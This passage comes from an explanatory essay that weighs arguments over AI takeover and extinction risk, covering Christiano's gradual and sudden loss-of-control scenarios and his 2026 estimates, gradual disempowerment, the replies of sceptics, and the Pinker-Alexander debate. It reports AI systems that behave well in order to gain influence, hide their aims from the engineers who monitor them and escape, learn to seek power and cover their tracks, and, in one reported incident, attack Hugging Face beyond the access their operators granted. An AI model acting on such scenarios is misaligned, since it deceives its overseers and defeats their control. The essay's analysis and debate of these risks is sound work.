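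His better reply is that an argument with fewer steps can leave conditions unstated without removing them. If disempowerment requires alignment to be hard, someone to release the system anyway, and everyone else to fail to contain it, then a person who guesses an overall probability of 30 per cent has taken a position on all three, perhaps without noticing. Splitting the argument into more steps doesn't always favour the optimists, either. A pessimist could list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, give each of them 90 per cent, and conclude that the chance of losing control is 47 per cent.

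Carlsmith has two broader worries about his own judgement, both of which suggest he may be overestimating the risk. His scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it.

### Losing control slowly

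Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that seek power, but Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes a way humans could lose control that might begin without any. Christiano observes that trial and error works best on goals that are quick and easy to measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. AI would widen this gap because it can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep those that improve the measurement.

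In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", a police force might, for example, use AI to make residents feel safer, and the AI might do it by suppressing complaints and hiding the force's failures. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while automated advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world. People would actually get richer for a while, and intelligent observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

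His post also describes a "bang". Some AI systems might come to want influence, and would behave well as long as doing so gained them more of it. During a war or a major cyberattack, people might become unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once, and the AI systems would then have no reason to keep behaving well. People could also lose control without violence, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that it had no effect.

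In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano discussed whether people could just switch everything back. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees doing work that humanity has delegated to them. By that stage, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI and would not want the change undone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need shrinks. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or employed. This could happen without anyone intending it, if each organisation chose the cheaper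 option for fear of losing to competitors that did.

Everyone could survive this process, but their survival would depend on decisions they could no longer influence. An economy that AI had made vastly richer could feed everybody with a tiny share of its output. People might keep their homes, their pensions and the right to vote, though voting would change little. Christiano's "whimper" scenario ends with humans spreading through the stars, where their values are one force among many. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way the process could go badly, in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford what they need to live.

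Some people who worry about the gradual route hold strong views about the danger and how to respond. In January 2026, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that humanity could be completely disempowered and go extinct, either quickly or gradually. The researcher thought this could be more likely than not and wanted an international ban on more powerful AI.

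*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human society breaks down. The objection is fair, because building better AI takes chip factories, power stations and investors, and a country with mass unemployment and failing institutions might not be able to keep all of them going. Christiano's point about countries that choose to slow down and fall behind answers only part of the objection, because it does not cover disruption that hits every country at once.

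The slow route gives people more time to respond than a sudden takeover would. Its particular danger is that there may never be a moment when most people agree they need to respond.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano had already said in 2019 that if AI advanced fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype of a sudden takeover. By September 2026 he thought AI might advance that fast. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) treated this as a notable shift by someone who had long expected gradual progress. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw more continuity and thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

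Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He said the numbers expressed his beliefs and were not based on a precise model.

Christiano's main reason was recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had predicted that its systems might be able to do all AI research within 18 months. Christiano was less certain and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He said the evidence was very uncertain about how strong the resulting loop would be, but thought six months of it could advance algorithms more than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed this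 much progress would produce a superintelligence.

Christiano was also worried about how companies train their agents. They reward agents for results and let them learn to get as much reward as they can, which in theory could teach an agent to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks. He wrote that recent incidents suggested the problem was no longer just theoretical. If developers built a superintelligence without better alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

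That wording allows for survivors. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that a takeover would kill most people at 11 per cent. His 2026 figures are also for loss of control, so quoting them as estimates of extinction overstates what he said.

Christiano's estimates were higher by November. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within that year at perhaps one in three if no one slowed down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

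At a public lecture in Toronto that same month, he compared the odds of a takeover to a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could, according to Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered collateral damage.

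His estimates of 4, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, all given within ten weeks, differ mostly because he was estimating different things. The 20 per cent covers collateral damage as well as takeover. The 50 per cent assumes that companies take no care, whereas the 10 per cent allows for some precautions. Only the 4 and 10 per cent estimates are of nearly the same thing, and his phrase "more like 10 than 1" is loose enough that 4 almost fits.

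Christiano also differs most from MIRI over the gap between the coin flip and the lower figures. He thinks that what companies do in the next few years, including slowing down, could change the odds a lot. But according to Patel's summary, he doubts that any one current method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will help find a solution as they improve, a hope Yudkowsky does not share.

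### Acting on a small chance of a very large loss

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10 per cent estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk from a plane or a drug. The comparison is good only up to a point, because aviation regulators have decades of crash records to work from and no such records exist for superintelligences. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

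People who favour costly prevention usually answer that the exact figure doesn't matter much. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that "we can't be confident humanity would survive". The 1 per cent is the chance of building the technology, not of dying from it, so the premise is easier to accept than it may seem. The post also calls only for urgent research and investment in precautions, not a halt.

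The arithmetic behind this kind of argument is simple:

value of a precaution = reduction in probability × size of the loss

About 8.3 billion people are alive. If a precaution cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would save 8.3 million lives on average. At $1 million a life, which is less than rich countries often spend to prevent a death, the precaution would be worth $8.3 trillion.

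One commenter on a related post, *The basic argument for AI safety*, put the chance of superintelligence in any particular decade far below 1 per cent. The commenter argued that language models are no evidence to the contrary because they lack abilities such as learning to plan. That argument is hard to maintain now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out a day's work.

A deeper objection is that this arithmetic will justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. Suppose someone counts all the people who might ever live and guesses the total at ten quadrillion. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten billion would then save a million lives on average, but no one could ever tell whether it had achieved anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined. In the best-known version, a mugger persuades a victim to hand over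 a wallet by promising an absurdly large reward, arguing that even a tiny chance of it is worth more than the wallet.

The Pascal's mugging objection has little force against an estimate of several per cent that counts only people now alive. Societies spend heavily on much smaller risks without facing that objection. It has more force against the way people arrive at the estimate. Carlsmith's own inputs allow anything from 1 to 40 per cent, and data can't refute a sceptic who thinks the true figure is 0.001 per cent. Carlsmith would say that refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the problem, because ignoring the danger means betting that it is very small.

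But prevention also has risks. A long worldwide halt might delay cures for diseases that kill millions, or give an advantage to any government that cheated. No one has solid probabilities for those outcomes either, and multiplying them by large enough stakes could make the halt look like the reckless choice. Kraus writes that uncertainty "cuts both ways", but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

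How much this uncertainty matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Philanthropists expected to give roughly $1.85 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026. If a life is valued at $1 million, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 1 in 4.5 million, so research and monitoring are easy to justify whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. A halt to AI development could cost hundreds of times as much. To justify one, its supporters need some evidence of how much it would reduce the risk, which even a careful estimate of the risk itself doesn't provide.

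## The case that AI-caused extinction is very unlikely

MIRI, Carlsmith and Christiano differ on how likely disaster is, but all put the chance of losing control to AI at several per cent or more. Some well-known academics think extinction is much less likely. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, called most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI can improve itself as fast as many of these scenarios require. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has yet to see a convincing account of how even a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone.

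Only one of these sceptics has to be right, because if extinction requires every step in an argument to hold, one very unlikely step makes extinction very unlikely.

### Intelligence without ambition

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. Humans are often ambitious and aggressive because they evolved by competing with one another. An AI system has no such history, so it could be extremely good at solving problems without wanting to rule anybody. In a 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson, Pinker mocked the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

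This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which his opponents also believe but use to argue that a superintelligence need not be kind. They disagree about instrumental convergence, the idea that a system has reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it cares about status. In *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, readers of the debate complained that Pinker had argued about the subject for years without showing he knew of this idea.

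Pinker's argument works well against the fear of science-fiction robots that resent their makers and want revenge. To answer the more careful argument for extinction risk, he also has to show that engineers would notice when a system had begun to gather resources or resist correction, and that they could fix it.

He goes some way towards this with a second argument, that the scenarios combine great competence with great stupidity. In the best-known one, someone tells an AI to make paperclips, and it turns human bodies into raw material. This requires an AI that can defeat humanity but can't see that nobody wanted this, and makers who are clever enough to build it but foolish enough to give it enormous power without testing it first.

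Current language models rarely follow a request literally while missing its obvious intent. They won't suggest burning a shirt to remove a stain, for example. But MIRI's researchers worry about a system that understands what its makers want but isn't guided by it. Better understanding would not fix that, and might even help the system work out what its testers wanted to see.

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. The cyberattack on Hugging Face showed that a system can do serious things its makers never asked for without an evolved love of power. But people discovered the attack, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Pinker's argument depends on the same being true of much more capable systems.

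### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Many of the scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement to take AI from useful to unstoppable in a few months or years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this idea depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't justified. He thinks such an ambitious claim needs strong evidence, which he doesn't find in its two leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. He doesn't claim to have shown that rapid self-improvement is impossible.

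Bostrom's version is the easier one to put into numbers:

speed of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Once AI systems do most of the AI research, the research effort grows with their intelligence. How fast their intelligence grows then depends on how hard it is to improve them further, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance". Suppose, for illustration, that effort is proportional to intelligence and that the first doubling of intelligence takes 18 months.

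| When intelligence doubles, difficulty... | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| halves | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 |
| stays the same | 18, 18, 18, 18 |
| doubles | 18, 36, 72, 144 |

In the top row, all possible doublings would happen within three years, while in the bottom row the first four take more than 22 years, even though AI is doing all the work.

Bostrom defended an assumption like the one in the top row by pointing to the history of computing. He suggested that hardware and software had improved so quickly that the intelligence of artificial systems had been doubling about every 18 months. According to *Summary*, a guide to the paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad objects that this confuses the power of computers with the intelligence they produce. Over fifty years, each improvement in hardware has produced a smaller gain in intelligence, which suggests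 that intelligence has become harder to improve.

Critics reply that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. A company can run many copies of an AI system, and if the copies earn money that pays for more chips, the number of researchers grows along with their ability. In standard economic models of innovation, growth accelerates under those conditions, even when new ideas become harder to find. Thorstad can accept this, because diminishing returns are only one of his five reasons for doubt. He would still question whether AI can replace people in most of the work, including building chip factories.

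The enormous improvement in AI between his paper and late 2026 doesn't settle which row of the table is closest to the truth. The companies also spent far more on chips and staff, so progress could have been rapid even if research was getting harder. They also hadn't handed all their research to AI, though OpenAI predicted that its systems might soon be able to do all of it.

MIRI's case for near-certain failure on the first critical try depends on a sudden leap, which is less likely if Thorstad is right. His argument is much less reassuring about superintelligence that arrives over twenty years through ordinary research, or about the gradual loss of control that Christiano and Kulveit describe.

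### How a clever machine would get power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, both of which changed the world. By "normal", the paper means that AI is a tool people can keep under control, not that it is unimportant. It argues that treating AI as something like a separate species is a mistake, and it describes superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

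In their view, safety depends on an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and intelligence alone doesn't provide that power. Humans today have much the same brains as humans of 20,000 years ago but can do far more, because they have better tools, institutions and knowledge. An AI system's power likewise depends on what people connect it to, such as bank accounts, laboratories or the controls of a power station. People can therefore limit its power even if they can't limit its intelligence, by giving it only the access a task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing cut-outs that stop it when something looks wrong.

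Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to grant that access slowly. In a set of slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. An invention is a new method or ability, such as a language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. In diffusion, people adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Each stage takes time, and a high score on a test of the model doesn't show that the product will be useful. Factory owners, for instance, got little benefit from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and methods, which took decades. Where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals, institutions have even more reason to wait. An AI that misread its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximiser would fail at many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a dangerous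 one.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences improve too. A model that helps a criminal find a flaw in software can also help the software's owner find and fix it first. Many defences also work no matter how the attack was made. An email filter, for example, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them.

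They added a companion guide in September 2025 and announced a book. By then the essay had many critics. *ai is not normal technology*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, argues that another year of evidence has counted against the essay, and suggests that people like it mainly because they want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

The progress of AI agents raises a more serious problem. By late 2026 customers were letting agents work for hours at a time, with access to their code and the internet, because the agents were more useful that way. An AI's power may start with the systems people connect it to, but an AI that is good enough at hacking can gain access to others. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a system can go beyond the access its operators meant to give it.

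Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't restrain the AI companies either. A hospital may take ten years to change its procedures, but a frontier company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without asking anyone. If the main danger comes from automated AI research, what matters is how quickly a few competing firms adopt new models.

Even so, the essay makes extinction look harder than it does in many of the stories. A system that had escaped its operators would still need money, equipment and people to do things for it, and each of these would give somebody a chance to notice. This is less reassuring about the slower kinds of disempowerment, in which people choose to connect AI to everything because it works.

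### From a takeover to the last survivor

Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Two days after the warning spread across the internet, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Cooper need not worry about that.

Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and took seriously Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he called that account "disconcerting (and plausible)" but disagreed about timing. He wrote that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. He also blames the warnings for making the AI companies richer. But he sees little reason to think that people who build AI know much about the rest of the world, and he thinks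 they know nothing about war, though their scenarios amount to the largest war in history.

Marcus thinks AI will presumably become superintelligent one day. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon, but for the sake of argument he supposes that they do try, and he sets aside the possibility of unplugging them. Even then, he argues, someone has to explain how a motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of the entire species, and he has never seen anyone do this well. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds its explanation unconvincing.

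People who warn of extinction usually reply that a chess beginner can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing how. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a cleverer opponent's exact plan. But everyone knows that checkmate is possible, and a single checkmate wins the game. Killing every human would mean reaching people on remote islands, in submarines and in sealed bunkers, and nobody has shown that this can be done. So Marcus can reasonably ask about the physical means, even if he can't expect to be told the strategy.

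Marcus's headline is about extinction by 2030, which is much easier to reject than extinction at any time. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, for example, covered the next decade, so someone could agree with Marcus about 2030 and still be very worried about 2036. His objection also barely applies to disempowerment, because an AI could take control of the world's governments and armies without killing people on remote islands.

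### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The most thorough recent argument between a sceptic and a believer began on X. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast written as a story. On 20 September 2026 he accused Pinker of calling people like him paranoid and challenged Pinker to a public debate.

Pinker declined on 26 September. He wrote that debates with an audience vote "are a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and that people who want to bet on a disagreement should bet on predictions that someone can check. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander warmly and denied having insulted him. He accepted that AI's dangers are real but stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios, starting with the paperclip maximiser.

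Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. He then addressed Pinker's four arguments, beginning with the nature of intelligence.

Pinker objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it can't know things about the world that nobody has observed or tested.

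Alexander says his argument doesn't require an all-knowing machine. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he argues that later models will continue to improve and eventually overtake people. He expects progress to level off at some point but knows of no good reason why it should do so just below the human level. He also notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

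He supports this with Pinker's own record. In 2022 critics pointed out that GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two. Alexander says Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 overcame them. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would "improve exponentially". By October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion.

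That record is a strong reason to distrust any argument from what AI can't do yet, but it does less to weaken Pinker's point about observation. Observation matters least in mathematics, because a model can find and check a proof without learning anything new about the world. It can't work out by thought alone how an unfamiliar virus would spread through a city. However, a capable AI could run experiments, or persuade people to run them, so the need for evidence would slow its learning without setting an upper limit on it.

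Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), opens with the darker ending of *AI 2027*. An AI called Consensus-1 waits until people believe they have solved alignment, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker remarks that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was only six weeks away. Since the killing in the story happens in 2030, an uneventful 2027 would not refute it.

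Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker asks what would have to be true for a figure of 30 per cent to be right. A condensed Chinese translation, 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), gives six conditions:

1. Someone builds a superhuman AI able to invent weapons such as self-spreading microscopic machines.
2. It forms the goal, or the intermediate goal, of killing every human.
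3. It hides this from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, wherever they live.
5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who wants to stay alive.
6. It carries out the whole plan without a fatal mistake.

To reach 30 per cent overall, the six need an average probability of about 82 per cent each:

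0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.30

If each had even odds, the combined probability would be less than 2 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) had earlier quoted Pinker making the same complaint, without the arithmetic, about people who reason by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

The list is a useful check for anyone persuaded by the vividness of the Consensus-1 story. But several of the conditions are stricter than necessary. An AI doesn't have to invent microscopic machines if engineered diseases and drones are enough. It doesn't need the goal of killing everyone if its factories make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, which is how Soares expects people to die. It could also make mistakes and recover from them, as people do in wars.

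The conditions are related, as MIRI's premises are. An AI that could hide its aims from expert engineers and escape from them would be unusually capable, and so more likely to obtain weapons and overcome resistance. This makes 82 per cent less absurd for the later conditions than it sounds. The figure is hardest to justify for the second and third conditions, where Alexander has to believe that dangerous goals will probably arise and that the people looking for them will probably miss them.

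Pinker and Alexander disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, observes that both consider AI dangerous, both want governments to regulate it and neither wants to ban it. Pinker's proposals include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power and thinks a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans may be the alternative if alignment research fails. Pinker also fears that talk of doom encourages panic and fatalism and, as 网易 reports, distracts from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that get out of control.

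Pinker and Alexander disagree about what a much more capable AI would be. Pinker expects a better tool, still uneven in its abilities, whose makers can test and correct it. Alexander expects a system that is better than people at nearly everything and may have goals its makers never intended. Robbins notes that they also disagree about the AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce. Pinker thinks this dependence protects people from disaster, while Alexander thinks people will give AI control of that production. Consensus-1 has its own factories and solar panels before it attacks, so the dependence would no longer protect people by then. It would still protect them if they refused to let an AI build such factories and solar panels.

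## The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry, and how journalists have covered them

Marcus blames the extinction warnings for making AI companies richer, and other critics say that this is their purpose. The suspicion predates the alarm of September 2026. In 2023, the year hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to them, also quotes critics in the Washington Post who thought the warnings sounded "closer to a religion than research".

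Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three accusations that often appear together. One is that the warnings advertise the product, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run an office. Another is that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The third, which he says is the most popular, is regulatory capture, in which big companies persuade governments to adopt rules that keep smaller rivals out. Alexander calls all three "clearly false", but his evidence is much stronger against some versions than others.

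These accusations affect how much anyone should rely on a company's word, but even if true, they would not show that AI is safe.

### Warnings as advertising

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they are also saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) made a similar case to Fortune's business readers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Some critics call the practice "criti-hype", which Jones (2026) explains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology.

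Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has argued this for longer than most. Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* reports that she and the sociologist Alex Hanna consider doom scenarios especially clever hype because they reuse an old science-fiction story about machines with minds of their own. In May 2026 she told the BBC that AI companies' warnings fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

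The science writer Philip Ball makes a version of the charge that is harder to answer, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, he argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that these men now seem to believe it. On his account, they think AI is so dangerous partly because they think so highly of the people who made it.

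Alexander's reply is a good argument against the idea that the warnings are a deliberate trick. In October 2013 Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others, and the published record runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. Many people with no product to sell are also worried, including a large share of academic AI researchers. Others gave up or risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Hinton left Google to warn people, Bengio turned to activism, and Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

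This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere fear can still benefit the industry. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has a reason both to fear it and to start an AI company. Salon (2024) asked why people who expect the race to end in catastrophe had funded, and in some cases founded, the companies taking part in it, which Amodei's views in 2013 don't explain.

There is little evidence that the warnings bring in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the rush that followed made more people worry about where AI was heading. In September 2026, AI shares fell while the warnings were at their loudest. Share prices fall for many reasons, but a campaign to raise them would have failed that week.

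Bender's complaint about "unsubstantiated" power is also weaker now. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had solved a famous problem in mathematics and attacked another company's computers without permission. Neither event shows that AI could kill everyone, but both make it hard to argue that the companies are inventing the abilities they warn about.

### Distraction from present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever executives believe, talk of existential risk gives them a very convenient way to avoid addressing the damage their products already do. She finds the timing suspicious because Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and against AI in classrooms.

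A more ordinary explanation for the timing is that Coxon had resigned a few days earlier and the executives had to say something. But Lennard's main point doesn't depend on the executives having had a plan. If politicians spend September discussing extinction, they have less time for polluted water near data centres.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader case in their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (hoping to enhance people through technology), effective altruism (trying to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any mental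 task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute, describes the resulting systems as harming marginalised groups and centralising power. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, adds that the language of extinction lets companies present themselves as "AI safety" organisations while they release unsafe products.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It is a weak argument against the warnings themselves, because an idea with disreputable origins can still be true. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on those origins. They argue that no one can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build systems with a defined purpose. Their position is oddly close to that of MIRI, which also wants to stop work on general systems and might make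 an exception for narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which asked for more research when scientists linked cigarettes to disease. AI companies, he argues, direct attention to future dangers instead. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

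That sequence is consistent with a successful distraction, but ordinary lobbying could also have produced it. The warnings also contributed to European regulation. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) records that in 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups drafting the Commission's code of practice for AI.

### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

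In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

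The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for testing so many, because the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance even if none of the hypotheses were true.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
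| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harm would be serious | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just misses |
| Immediate harm would be serious | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

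The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and most of the changes in worry about immediate harm were upward too. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is what would happen if the headlines distracted people from immediate harm. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every harm, rather than one of each kind. In that experiment, all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

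So reading about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about present harms. But participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without giving anything up, whereas parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and says the finding leaves open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also read only five headlines in one sitting, whereas the coverage in September 2026 lasted for weeks. Hoes kept her claim within these limits, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

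Another possibility is that companies tolerate talk of extinction because so few people act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months later Coxon's post did produce pressure, at least for a while, so any company counting on extinction talk to keep people passive was mistaken. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggests that AI's importance to the American public rose more in one week than in the previous year.

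### Rules that favour large companies

The capture charge depends on the fact that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law required every new model to pass safety tests costing $20 million. A company that spends billions on training could easily afford them, but a start-up might have to close. If the large company's staff also helped write the tests, the company would have gained a good deal from warning about the danger.

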